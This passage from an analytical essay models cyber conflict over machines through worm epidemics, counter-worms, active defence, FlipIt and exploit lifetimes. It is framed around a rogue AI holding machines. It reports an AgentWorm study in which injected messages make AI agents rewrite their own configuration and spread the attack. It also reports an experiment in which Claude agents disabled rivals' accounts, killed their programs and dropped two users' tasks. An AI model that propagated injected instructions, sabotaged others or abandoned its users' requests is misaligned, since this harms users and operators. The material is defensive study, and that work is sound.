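This result depends on having the patch early. Shakkottai and Srikant assume that the patch starts spreading when the worm has infected 25 machines. At Code Red's speed, a two-hour delay would let the worm reach about 900 machines first, and their solution then gives a peak of about 53,000 infected machines instead of 1,800. Against Slammer, two hours would have been far too late. They also assume that infected machines install the patch as readily as healthy ones, although an attacker who controls a machine may be able to block it.

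Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, reach a similar conclusion for patches that travel through a network of dedicated servers. The final number of infected machines grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate, so moderate improvements in patching speed can prevent a large share of infections. They consider automatic patching feasible if something limits how fast infected machines can scan for targets.

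### The vulnerable share in a network of one million

Suppose that in the example network each infected machine would infect 0.5 others per day if every machine it tried were vulnerable, and operators clean a tenth of the infected machines per day. As in the SIS model, cleaned machines can catch the worm again. If V machines are vulnerable, including those already infected, then

dI/dt = 0.5 × I × (V − I)/1,000,000 − 0.1 × I.

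The reproduction number is 0.5 times the vulnerable share, divided by 0.1. When it exceeds one, infections settle at V − 200,000.

| Vulnerable machines | Reproduction number | Infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 200,000 (20%) | 1 | 0 |
| 250,000 (25%) | 1.25 | 50,000 |
| 400,000 (40%) | 2 | 200,000 |
| 800,000 (80%) | 4 | 600,000 |

If 40% of machines are vulnerable, an attacker who starts with 50,000 machines reaches 100,000 in 11 days and 190,000 in about 40. An attacker who starts with one machine takes about 122 days to reach 100,000 and 152 to reach 190,000. Both end up with 200,000, as would an attacker who seized all 400,000 vulnerable machines on the first day and then lost some of them.

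The defenders keep 800,000 machines, a majority of four to one, and never get rid of the worm. To eliminate it, they would have to cut the vulnerable share to 20% or clean machines twice as fast.

The equation describes averages, but a worm on a single machine may die out by luck. If the reproduction number is 2 and infected machines are cleaned at a constant rate, this happens half the time. If the worm starts on ten machines, it happens about one time in a thousand. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) therefore models the early stage as a branching process, which tracks the random number of new infections that each machine causes.

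Second, a worm that is bound to die out can still last a long time. If 10% of machines are vulnerable and the attacker starts with 50,000, it holds about 5,000 after 39 days and loses the last one after almost seven months. That could be long enough for a rogue AI that needed the machines only briefly.

### A worm among AI agents

Epidemic models now also cover AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built for OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active instances. A message leads an agent to add hostile instructions to its own configuration file, and the agent then passes them on to others. The worm uses whatever model the victim already runs instead of carrying its own. In 2,250 trials on an isolated network, the full cycle succeeded 63% of the time, with rates from 40% to 84%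 across five language models.

Zhang and colleagues then projected how the worm would spread through 40,000 agents. They too used an SIS model. Each infected agent meets five others per cycle of interaction, and operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. If p is the success rate, the reproduction number is

ln(1 + 5p) / −ln(1 − 0.05).

This gives 21 for the most resistant model and 32 for the least resistant, and 95% to 97% of agents end up infected. If operators clean half of infected agents per cycle, 37% to 58% of agents still end up infected.

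Only the success rate in this formula comes from the experiments. Zhang and colleagues assumed the five contacts, the 5% cleaning rate and a network in which all agents have the same number of contacts. At the average success rate, the worm would die out if each agent met only one other per cycle and operators cleaned half of the infected agents. The projection also holds the success rate constant. But in one version of the attack, where agents had to rewrite the instructions, the wording became vaguer as it passed from agent to agent, and the worm traveled only three steps on average.

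Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to be slower, partly because people may notice the odd messages and some operators change the default settings. The reproduction number of 21 to 32 therefore comes from a scenario, whereas the growth rates of Code Red and Slammer come from real outbreaks.

The formula does help to compare defences. Written warnings in the agents' instructions cut the success rate from 65% to 37% in the best case. At 5% cleaning, this only lowers the reproduction number from about 28 to 20. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) argues that no patch can remove the weakness, because the worm exploits the same instruction-following that makes agents useful. However, Zhang and colleagues stopped the worm completely with a sandbox, an isolated environment that discards changes to the configuration file. The agents could still be deceived, but the infection did not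 last. None of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on.

### Who can infect whom

Uniform mixing was a fair assumption for Code Red, which could try any address directly. Zou and colleagues exclude email viruses from their model because they spread through people's address books. Code Red II, an unrelated worm from August 2001, chose seven out of eight targets near its own address. Staniford and colleagues found Code Red II much harder to model because vulnerable machines cluster in some parts of the network.

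Uneven connections can help the attacker. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the infection rate a worm needs to persist falls towards zero in a scale-free network, where a few machines have very many connections. A defender who calculated this threshold from the average number of connections could wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

One refinement replaces the single reproduction number with a next-generation matrix, a table that gives, for each type of infected machine, how many machines of each type it infects. The overall reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which infections eventually multiply in each generation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with two classes of agent. An infected agent of the first class infects 0.75 others of its own class and 0.40 of the second.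 An infected agent of the second class infects 0.45 of its own and 0.55 of the first. Neither class could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.09. Isolating messages, removing infected agents faster and other measures lower it to 0.38 in the example.

In *Distributed interaction between computer virus and patch* (2017), Yang, Li and colleagues give every machine its own infection and patching rates. The virus and the patch can travel through different networks, and in the long run either one, both or neither can survive. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) derives separate thresholds for the communities within a network.

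These models overcome the objection to uniform mixing only if we know who can reach whom. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, found that this is easy to get wrong. In one of the public setups for testing AI agents that they examined, information could pass between two test environments that were supposed to be separate. They also argue that a reproduction number has to be estimated for each deployment and cannot be inferred from a test of whether one agent influences another. Their experiments did not show an outbreak that spread by itself.

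### Changing rates and active defenders

The two-factor model partly addresses the objection to fixed rates, because its spread rate falls with congestion and its rate of protection rises with awareness. But users may also drop their protection when the danger seems to have passed, for example by switching off a traffic filter. *Selfish Response to Epidemic Propagation* allows for this by treating protection as a reversible choice.

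The attacker can adapt too. In *Optimal Attack Strategies in a Dynamic Botnet Defense Model* (Shang, 2012), the person who controls a network of compromised machines can adjust the infection rate over time. In Yang and colleagues' model, new viruses make patched machines vulnerable again, so the attacker resembles an opponent with a supply of exploits more than a single worm. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) includes relapse and vaccination, and calculates the best control measures over time.

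Such models are more realistic but harder to test. Each new behaviour needs its own equation and parameters, and a defender facing a new attacker will not know the parameter values. The threshold at a reproduction number of one is still useful for judging whether the infection is growing at a given moment, but a long-run forecast like the 200,000 machines in the example holds only if both sides keep behaving the same way.

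The assumption that the defender is passive matters most for the value of a compute majority. Many sites began filtering the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable host. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic. Sellke and colleagues designed an automatic strategy for containing a worm in its early stages, and Shakkottai and Srikant's patch spreads from machine to machine without waiting for central servers.

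When a patch spreads this way, healthy machines can harm the attacker. The attacker then loses machines at a rate proportional to the number infected times the number patched, as in Lanchester's linear law. An initial majority can therefore be decisive if its machines already have the patch and pass it on. If the 950,000 defended machines did this, even slowly, the attacker's 50,000 could only shrink. If they only waited for updates, the attacker could target any that were still unpatched, and the patched machines would not clean the infected ones.

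## The view that cyber conflict is a contest for control of machines

A patch that spreads from machine to machine turns an outbreak into a contest, because the attacker loses every machine that defenders clean. Some researchers have built models on this idea. In these models, every machine belongs to one side or the other, rather than being destroyed or simply staying infected until its operator cures it. Each side uses the machines it holds to take more, and the attacker can gain only what the defender loses.

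### Counter-worms

The Blaster worm began spreading on Windows computers on 11 August 2003, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. A week later, someone released a second worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and then searched for other machines to infect. Researchers call such a program a counter-worm or white worm.

Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but its search for more machines to infect produced so much traffic that it disrupted whole networks, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy. It also restarted computers without their owners' permission. By 19 August, a news outlet had run a headline saying that the "friendly" worm was "wreaking havoc".

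Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy (2007), in *Encounter-based worms*, modeled fights between worms on mobile devices that infect each other by short-range radio when their owners meet. They treat Welchia against Blaster as a one-sided fight. The counter-worm removes the malicious worm and protects healthy machines, and the malicious worm can do nothing in return. Let S be the number of vulnerable machines, M the number held by the malicious worm and C the number held by the counter-worm. If both worms spread at the same rate β and every machine is always switched on, the model reduces to

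dS/dt = −βS(M + C),

dM/dt = βSM − βMC,

dC/dt = βSC + βMC.

The malicious worm grows only while vulnerable machines outnumber those with the counter-worm. The counter-worm takes over both vulnerable machines and those with the malicious worm, and never loses a machine, so it ends up with all of them however late it starts. But a late start lets the malicious worm do a lot of damage first. If each worm starts on one machine in a large network, the malicious worm peaks at about 17% of machines. If the malicious worm already holds 50,000 of a million machines when the counter-worm starts on one, the malicious worm peaks at 99%. Changing β alters how long this takes but not the size of the peak, since it changes the speed of both worms equally. In simulations based on recorded encounters between mobile users, Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy found that starting the counter-worm promptly and making machines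 immune beforehand seemed to work best.

The result is different if each worm can lock the other out of the machines it holds. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy call this a two-sided fight, and they were motivated partly by the rivalry between the NetSky, Bagle and MyDoom worms. The worms then compete only for the machines that neither holds. If they spread equally fast, the ratio between them never changes, so a worm with a majority of the infected machines takes the same proportion of the remaining ones. Suppose the attacker's worm holds 5,000 machines, the defender's holds 95,000 and another 900,000 are vulnerable. At equal speeds, the attacker ends up with 50,000 machines and keeps them. If the attacker's worm spreads twice as fast, it ends up with about 284,000.

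### When both sides can retake machines

*A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics* (Xu, Lu and Li, 2013) models active defence, in which defended machines send out programs that clean compromised ones. Every machine is either compromised or secure, but secure machines can still be compromised, so a machine can switch between the two states any number of times.

What happens to a machine depends on its neighbours, the machines that can reach it. Let x be the fraction of them that the defenders hold. Defenders retake a compromised machine at the rate f(x), which Xu and colleagues call the combat-power function. It rises from 0, when all the neighbours are hostile, to 1, when all are secure. The attacker takes a secure machine at the rate 1 − f(x). The probability B that the defenders hold a given machine then changes as

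dB/dt = f(x) − B.

If secure machines are spread evenly, x and B are equal, and the number of secure machines grows whenever f(x) is greater than x. The shape of f therefore determines the outcome. Xu and colleagues proved results for four shapes and checked them in simulated networks of 2,000 machines.

| Combat-power function | Who wins | Simulated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold | The defenders if they start above the threshold, otherwise the attacker | With a threshold of 1/3, defenders who start with 40% win and those who start with 20% lose |
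| S-shaped, crossing f(x) = x at a threshold | The same | With a threshold of 1/2, defenders who start with 60% win and those who start with 40% lose |
| Always above x, such as √x | The defenders, from almost any start | Defenders who start with 2% win |
| Always below x, such as x² | The attacker, from almost any start | Defenders who start with 98% lose |

The last two rows show how little a majority can be worth. If the attacker's methods are better at every share, defenders with 49 times as many machines still lose all of them. Defenders with better methods could recover even a fully compromised network by cleaning a few machines by hand and letting those clean the rest.

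The borderline case, f(x) = x, is called the voter model, because each machine in effect copies the state of a random neighbour. On average, neither side gains. If every machine has the same number of connections, an attacker who starts with 5% of the machines has a 5% chance of eventually taking them all.

Where there is a threshold, network structure matters too. Suppose the threshold is 1/2 and every machine in one company has at least 80% of its connections inside the company. Defenders who start with more than 62.5% of the company's machines will recover the rest even if the attacker holds everything outside, while defenders who start with less than 37.5% will lose them all even if everything outside is secure. A conflict can therefore end with each side in permanent control of a different part of the network.

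In large random networks, the defenders win if their machines start with more than the threshold fraction of all connections. Counting connections instead of machines makes little difference when machines have similar numbers of connections, but a large difference in a scale-free (power-law) network. Xu and colleagues found the largest effect in networks where the number of machines with k connections falls as 1/k². In such a network, if the most connected machine has 60 times as many connections as the least connected, the best-connected 11% of machines have half of all connections, and the best-connected 5% have about a third. If an attacker holds that 5%, the defenders have 19 times as many machines as the attacker but only about twice as many connections.

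Xu and colleagues also conclude that active defence removes a built-in advantage of the attacker. Extra connections help malware spread when defenders only clean their own machines, as in one-sided epidemic models, but not in the active-defence equations. But this is partly because f depends on the fraction of hostile neighbours rather than their number, so a machine with 100 hostile neighbours out of 200 is in no more danger than a machine with one out of two. An epidemic model with the same rule would also lose the effect, even without active defence.

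### Mixed and unstable outcomes

The rule that the two sides' rates always add up to 1 is also restrictive, because it makes a better attack mean a worse defence. Zheng, Lu and Xu drop this rule in *Active Cyber Defense Dynamics Exhibiting Rich Phenomena* (2015). They give the attack its own function, g(x), and let the malware and the cleaning programs travel through different networks.

In one set of examples, the attacker takes secure machines at the rate 1 − x, the hostile share of their neighbours. If the defenders' cleaning rate, f(x), is x² + x, they win from any start, and if it is x², they lose. With x² + x/2, whoever starts with more than half the machines wins. With 2x − 2x², the two sides end up with half each from any mixed start, because the defenders' cleaning becomes less effective once they hold more than half. A stable split can therefore arise without separate clusters if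 a side loses effectiveness as it grows, for instance because defenders relax when most machines are secure.

Some combinations never settle. Zheng and colleagues show this with

f(x) = 4x − 4x²  and  g(x) = ν²(x − ½)²,

where ν sets the strength of the attack. At ν = 3, the defenders' share settles at 70%. Above about 3.8, it swings up and down for ever, and above 5 the system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting position grow until nobody could forecast the outcome. Cutting connections can have the same effect. In another example, deleting more than 36% of the connections available to the malware made the dynamics chaotic. Zheng and colleagues advise defenders to keep out of such regions, because they could no longer measure or predict how secure the network was.

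These examples are a weak guide to real conflict. With this g(x), the attack has no effect when the sides are level and is strongest when one side holds nearly everything, even if that side is the defender, so it would continue at full strength with no hostile machines left to launch it. Zheng and colleagues' own conditions for the model rule out both this and a cleaning rate that falls to zero when every machine is secure. The examples prove that equations of this type can be chaotic, but not that a plausible attack would make them so.

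To prevent a repeat of Welchia, Zheng and colleagues propose that cleaning programs carry a digital signature, that an organisation's computers run only programs with a valid one, and that its firewall block cleaning programs from leaving its network. These measures would stop a counter-worm from spreading to other people's machines, but they would also stop one organisation's healthy machines from helping another's. The 950,000 defended machines would therefore fight as a collection of small forces.

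Neither group estimated its functions from a real conflict. Xu and colleagues suggest estimating them through experiments with attack and defence tools, and Zheng and colleagues leave systematic validation of their models to later work.

### When neither side can see who holds the machine

A cleaning program has to recognise a compromised machine before it can clean it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) instead models a contest in which neither side knows who is in control. Two players compete for one resource, such as a computer or a password. Either can take it at any moment, and whoever moved last holds it. A player learns that the other has moved only by making a move. An operator might move by reinstalling the software, and an attacker by breaking in again. Each player tries to maximise its time in control minus a penalty for each move it makes.

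Suppose the operator and the attacker both move at regular intervals, but neither knows the other's timing. If the operator moves at rate d and the attacker at a lower rate r, each break-in lasts half of the operator's interval on average, so the attacker holds the machine for a fraction r/(2d) of the time. An operator who moves twice as often as the attacker still loses control of the machine for a quarter of the time.

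How often each side moves depends on how many hours of use of the machine a move must gain to be worth making. Let this be k for the operator and K for the attacker. If k is less than K, then in equilibrium the operator moves once every 2K hours and the attacker once every 2K²/k hours. The attacker then holds the machine for a fraction k/(2K) of the time.

For example, if reinstalling costs one hour of use and breaking in costs ten, the operator reinstalls every 20 hours and the attacker breaks in every 200. The attacker then holds the machine 5% of the time. Across a million such machines, about 50,000 would be compromised at any time, though which ones would keep changing. If the cost of breaking in fell to two hours, the attacker's share would rise to 25%, and at half an hour it would be 75%. In FlipIt, the defender's 95% share results from the two sides' move costs, and it does not protect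 the defender if the cost of breaking in falls.

Predictable defence can be much worse than these figures suggest. An attacker who learns when the operator last reinstalled can break in right after each reinstallation and hold the machine almost all the time. Reinstalling at random intervals prevents this. An operator can also reinstall so often that break-ins are no longer worth the effort, and a rational attacker gives up. That works less well against a rogue AI that values each hour on a machine more than a criminal would, because fewer hours of use are enough to justify a break-in.

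### An illustration of when a starting share matters

FlipIt treats each machine separately, so holding many machines gives neither side any help with the next one. In the threshold models, it can decide everything. A small model shows what makes the difference. It is only an illustration, with no data behind it. Let x now be the attacker's share of all machines, and let

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a p(x) − b p(1 − x)].

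The factor x(1 − x) is the rate at which hostile and defended machines meet. The coefficient a measures how well the attacker takes machines in those meetings, and b measures how well the defenders retake them. (In the Lanchester equations, a was the defender's coefficient.) The function p describes how much a side's effectiveness depends on its share.

If p is constant, say p = 1, size gives no extra effectiveness, and the faster side wins from any starting share. If the attacker is faster, its share grows as in the SI model, with a − b in place of β, and a small starting share only delays its win.

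If p is proportional to share, the expression in brackets becomes ax − b(1 − x). This is positive only when

x > b/(a + b).

If the two sides are equally good, the threshold is 50%. An attacker four times as good as the defender needs to start with 20%, and one that starts with 5% must be more than 19 times as good. More generally, if p(x) = xⁿ, an attacker that starts with 5% must be more than 19ⁿ times as good.

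| How effectiveness grows with a side's share | Advantage an attacker with 5% needs |
|---|---|
| Not at all (n = 0) | More than 1 |
| As the square root (n = ½) | More than 4.4 |
| In proportion (n = 1) | More than 19 |
| As the square (n = 2) | More than 361 |

The figures 19 and 361 are the same as under Lanchester's linear and square laws, although no machine is destroyed here. A majority can therefore also be decisive in a contest for control, provided each machine becomes more effective as its side holds more machines.

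The two sides need not benefit equally from size. If only the attacker's effectiveness is proportional to its share of machines, it must be more than 20 times as good as the defenders to win from 5%. If only the defenders' effectiveness is proportional to their share, the attacker must be more than 0.95 times as good. Defenders who hold 95% of machines are close to full effectiveness in either case, so the result depends mainly on whether the attacker's effectiveness grows with its share. An attacker that can run a good exploit as well from one machine as from 50,000 is close to the case of constant p. An attacker that has to overwhelm its targets with traffic or pool its computing power to find new flaws is closer to the proportional case.

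### Claude agents competing for a server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents fought over a machine. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each copy to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language. The three tasks were incompatible, and the agents did not know about one another at first. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs with each of six models.

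All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own software as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, every agent accepted a truce, or the agents never reached a settlement.

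With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 settled about 60% of their runs by force, according to Business Insider figures quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*. They also left dozens of runs unsettled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked the others out before restoring their access and negotiating a truce. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. In one of these runs, the agent using the language Rust proposed the contest expecting to win, and the other two gave up their tasks. As *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out, the agents settled their conflict by dropping what two of the three users had asked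 for.

Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents full administrator rights. The percentages therefore describe how such conflicts end once they start, not how often they happen. The agents also opposed each other only because of their instructions, and many made peace once they realised this. A rogue AI whose aims really conflicted with the defenders' would have less reason to make peace.

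The experiment provides little evidence on whether ten agents with one task would beat a single agent with another, because each side had only one agent and there was only one server to win. FlipIt and the active-defence equations assume that the loser can always try to take the machine back, and the experiment shows how that assumption can fail. All three agents had the same rights on the shared server, so whoever revoked the others' access first could end the contest with one move. The rightful operator of a real machine often has an advantage the agents lacked, such as physical access or control of the power supply. The operator can then retake the machine even after a complete lockout, but may have to send a technician, which is much slower than regaining access remotely.

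Other experiments give some evidence on whether AI agents become more effective as their numbers grow. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws while sharing findings on a forum. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. But the independent agents were told to search only the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about as many flaws per token. This is close to constant p, where more agents do more work but each agent is no more effective than it would be alone.

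On tasks where agents depend on one another, larger groups can do worse. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, larger groups merged a smaller fraction of their proposed changes into the shared program. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested everyday tasks with shared resources in four simulated settings. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some teams stalled as they grew. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. None of these tasks involved fighting an opponent, but the results give no reason to assume that a large network of loyal AI systems will automatically fight better per machine than a small one.

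Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code the same name. If defenders run the same model on every machine, all the copies might overlook the same intrusion.

### Occupying machines to deny them to a rogue AI

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what governments could do if a rogue AI had already spread through computers around the world. Two of the options are to damage electronics over a wide area with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, and to shut down the global internet. Both would affect healthy machines as well as hostile ones and do enormous harm to people who depend on those systems, and neither would be sure to reach every copy of the AI.

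The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with software. A "hunter-killer" AI would seek out and destroy copies of the rogue AI, much as Welchia deleted Blaster. "Digital vermin" would instead spread through networks and compete with it for computing power. A program capable enough to win such a contest could itself escape control, or the rogue AI could turn it to its own use.

Digital vermin could slow a rogue AI without removing it from a machine, because a program that uses most of the machine's processor time leaves little for anything else. The two sides would then be competing for fractions of each machine. Models that allow each machine only two states leave out this possibility.

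How much the vermin harm defenders depends on whether they can distinguish compromised machines from others. Suppose they take 90% of the processor time on each of a million equally powerful machines, 50,000 of which are compromised. The rogue AI loses the equivalent of 45,000 machines, and everyone else loses 855,000. If the vermin ran only on compromised machines, the defenders would lose nothing, but anyone who could identify those machines could often disconnect or wipe them instead. Vermin would be most useful on machines that defenders know to be compromised and can reach over the network, but cannot clean or switch off.

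## Whether exploits are used up when they are used

An attacker who loses a machine can try to retake it, but only with an exploit that still works. In the simple epidemic models, exploits never stop working, while in Spey and Rogozinski's combat model the attacker can lose a weapon because of a single detection.

Each treatment is right about one property of exploits. Any number of machines can run the same code, but a single discovery by defenders may make every copy useless. How closely exploits resemble ammunition therefore depends on how often defenders notice attacks and how fast they patch.

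### A thousand machines before anyone notices

Suppose defenders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing each use of an exploit, and each use compromises one machine. If the uses are independent, the chance that n of them all go unnoticed is

(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ.

On average, the exploit will then have compromised 1,000 machines by the time someone notices it, but the number varies widely by chance. There is about a 10% chance that defenders notice within the first 100 uses, and a 14% chance that they still haven't after 2,000.

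The average number of machines compromised before an exploit is burned is the same whether one machine is attacking or a hundred. If that average is 1,000 and each attacking machine compromises ten others a day, one attacker reaches it in 100 days and a hundred attackers reach it in one. Each of the hundred then compromises only ten machines before the exploit is burned.

A hundred soldiers with a hundred rounds each can fire 10,000 rounds, and finding one of them gives the enemy no advantage against the other 99. But a hundred machines running the same exploit share one secret, and whoever discovers it can act against all of them.

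If every machine received a patch the moment someone noticed the attack, extra attacking machines would bring only speed. Slow patching changes this. Let r be the number of machines the attacker takes per day at first, D the number of days between discovery and the release of a patch, and τ the average number of days a machine then takes to install it. If machines install the patch at a constant rate, the unpatched share t days after release is e^(−t/τ), and the attacker's daily gains shrink in proportion. Adding up those gains over all later days gives rτ, so the expected total is about

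1,000 + r(D + τ).

The table assumes that the patch takes 14 days to appear and another 30 days on average to install. It also assumes that targets remain plentiful and that captured machines don't join the attack.

| Attacking machines | Time until noticed | Taken by then | Taken afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 1,000 | 440 | 1,440 |
| 10 | 10 days | 1,000 | 4,400 | 5,400 |
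| 100 | 1 day | 1,000 | 44,000 | 45,000 |

With a hundred attacking machines, nearly all of the damage comes after the exploit has been discovered. In the network of a million machines, an attacker with 50,000 would take over its first thousand machines in about three minutes. At that rate it could attack all 950,000 defended machines within two days, well before the patch appeared. Stealth hardly matters to an attack on that scale. The main limits are how many machines have the flaw and how quickly their operators can disconnect them or protect them without a patch.

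Real uses of an exploit are not independent. A thousand intrusions in one day may attract more attention than a thousand spread over three months, and a bank's security team is more likely to notice an intrusion than a household is. Defenders may also notice an intrusion without working out which flaw the attacker used, in which case the exploit remains usable.

### When to use a cyber weapon

The risk of losing an exploit gives its owner a reason to save it, but the flaw may also disappear while the owner waits. The political scientist Max Smeets argued in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyber weapons are transitory, meaning they can do harm only for a limited period. The length of that period depends on the flaw and on the skills of the attacker and the defender.

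Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this choice into a model. It has three main ingredients:

- Stealth, S, is the probability that the weapon will still work next year if its owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if its owner does not use it.
- The stakes, s, are what the owner would gain by using it now. The owner knows the current stakes, but knows only how likely various stakes are in future years.

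The owner uses the weapon whenever the stakes reach a threshold T. If V is the weapon's value, G(T) the average gain when the owner uses it, and w the discount that makes next year's gains worth less than this year's, then

V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV.

The first part covers years in which the owner uses the weapon and may keep it. The second covers years of waiting. The best threshold follows from comparing the two choices in a single year. Using the weapon is worth s + wSV, and waiting is worth wPV, so the owner should use it when

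s > w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from exposing the weapon. It is large when the weapon is valuable, would last if unused, and would probably not survive use.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a die. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and using the weapon halves its chance of surviving the year. A weapon that would last forever if unused is worth 7.69, and its owner should wait until the stakes are at least 4. A weapon with only a 10% chance of lasting the year if unused is worth 3.66, and its owner should use it at once, whatever the stakes. Persistence thus favors waiting, but stealth favors earlier use. With P at 0.8, raising S from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because an owner who can probably use the weapon again has little reason to wait.

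Rare but very high stakes also favor patience. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the everlasting weapon should wait for one of the top two faces instead of the top three. Criminals who steal card numbers face similar stakes every day, so they do best to use an exploit immediately and keep using it until it stops working. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who is waiting for high stakes.

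The model's case studies do little to test it. Axelrod and Iliev argue that Stuxnet's makers had reason to use it early because it relied on four zero-days, any of which someone might have fixed, and because it was stealthy enough to stay hidden for 17 months. Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco reached 30,000 workstations but had little stealth, which should have favored waiting. They explain its early use by high stakes. For Chinese espionage at moderate stakes, they suggest either low persistence or high stealth. Nobody measured stakes, stealth or persistence beforehand, and the model can be made to fit almost any timing by adjusting the three.

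It also treats "use" as one event. In the example with a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery, S would be P multiplied by 0.999ⁿ for an attacker who uses the exploit n times a year. For a spy with 100 targets, S would be about 90% of P, so the exploit can be durable. The same exploit can be nearly single-use for someone who attacks 3,000 machines, because S would be only 5% of P.

### How long exploits last

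The best data on how long exploits last come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study that obtained records of 207 exploits from a private stockpile. A group of professional researchers, whose customers included governments, had built or bought the exploits between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone else had since made each flaw public.

Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from 127 of the exploits using survival analysis, a method from medical research that allows for subjects who are still alive when the study ends. Half lasted at least 5.07 years from the discovery of the flaw until its disclosure. A quarter lasted no more than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. The average was 6.9 years, though they had to extrapolate because many flaws were still secret. No type of flaw or software had a clearly longer life than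 the others, but the sample was too small to rule out real differences.

Two omissions bias these estimates in opposite directions. The group withheld 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations. The flaws they relied on were presumably still secret, so including them would probably have raised the estimates. Ablon and Bogart also left out 21 exploits that no longer worked on current software because developers had rewritten the code without noticing the flaws. Counting those exploits as dead would have lowered the estimates.

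The study is weaker evidence on whether use destroys exploits. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits were lost because someone changed the code or, less often, because another researcher found the same flaw. None of them thought that a customer's use had exposed one, but they didn't know how, or even whether, their customers used the exploits. Careful espionage against a few targets would also expose an exploit much less than a worm would. The lifetimes are therefore closer to a measure of how long flaws persist than of how well exploits escape detection when used.

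Ablon and Bogart also report that in a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile, and over 90 days, less than 1%. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) disagreed with these low rates in *Taking Stock*. They collected 2,679 flaws, mostly of high or critical severity, from the records of four open-source projects and counted how many had at least two independent discoverers.

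| Software | Flaws | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are corrected from a first version, in which the rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher. Herr and colleagues lowered them after gaining access to more records and removing duplicates that did not come from two different finders, including some that Google's automatic testing system had generated for Chrome.

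The method probably still misses many rediscoveries, because it counts only people who report flaws. People have little reason to report a flaw after the patch is out, and criminals and spies who find one usually tell nobody. On the other hand, flaws that volunteers report to software makers may be easier to find than those a professional group keeps for its customers, and more people find the easier ones. Herr and colleagues think differences in data and method explain much of the gap between the two studies.

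The gap is also smaller than the headline figures suggest. If half of a stockpile survives for 5.07 years, the average loss is about 13% a year. That is more than twice the 5.7% in the same RAND study and almost exactly the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found. The 5.7% is a median across one-year periods, and losses varied widely between periods. The match with Herr and colleagues is partly a coincidence, because they measured duplicate reports before a patch, not how long a secret exploit lasts. Still, an annual persistence of about 0.87 fits the lifetime data better than the 0.94 that the 5.7% figure implies.

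The main evidence on exploits in actual use comes from *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012). The two Symantec researchers searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for malware that exploited known flaws, then checked which files had appeared before the flaw they exploited became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited as zero-days. According to eWeek, the attacks started 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days.

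If such attacks came to light at a constant rate, an average of 312 days would mean that about 31% stayed secret for a full year. That is well below the persistence of 0.87, which suggests that use shortens an exploit's life considerably. But the comparison is rough, because the two samples contain different kinds of exploits and Bilge and Dumitras could only include attacks on flaws that were eventually disclosed. Their sample therefore leaves out zero-day attacks still undiscovered by 2012, some of which may have lasted much longer.

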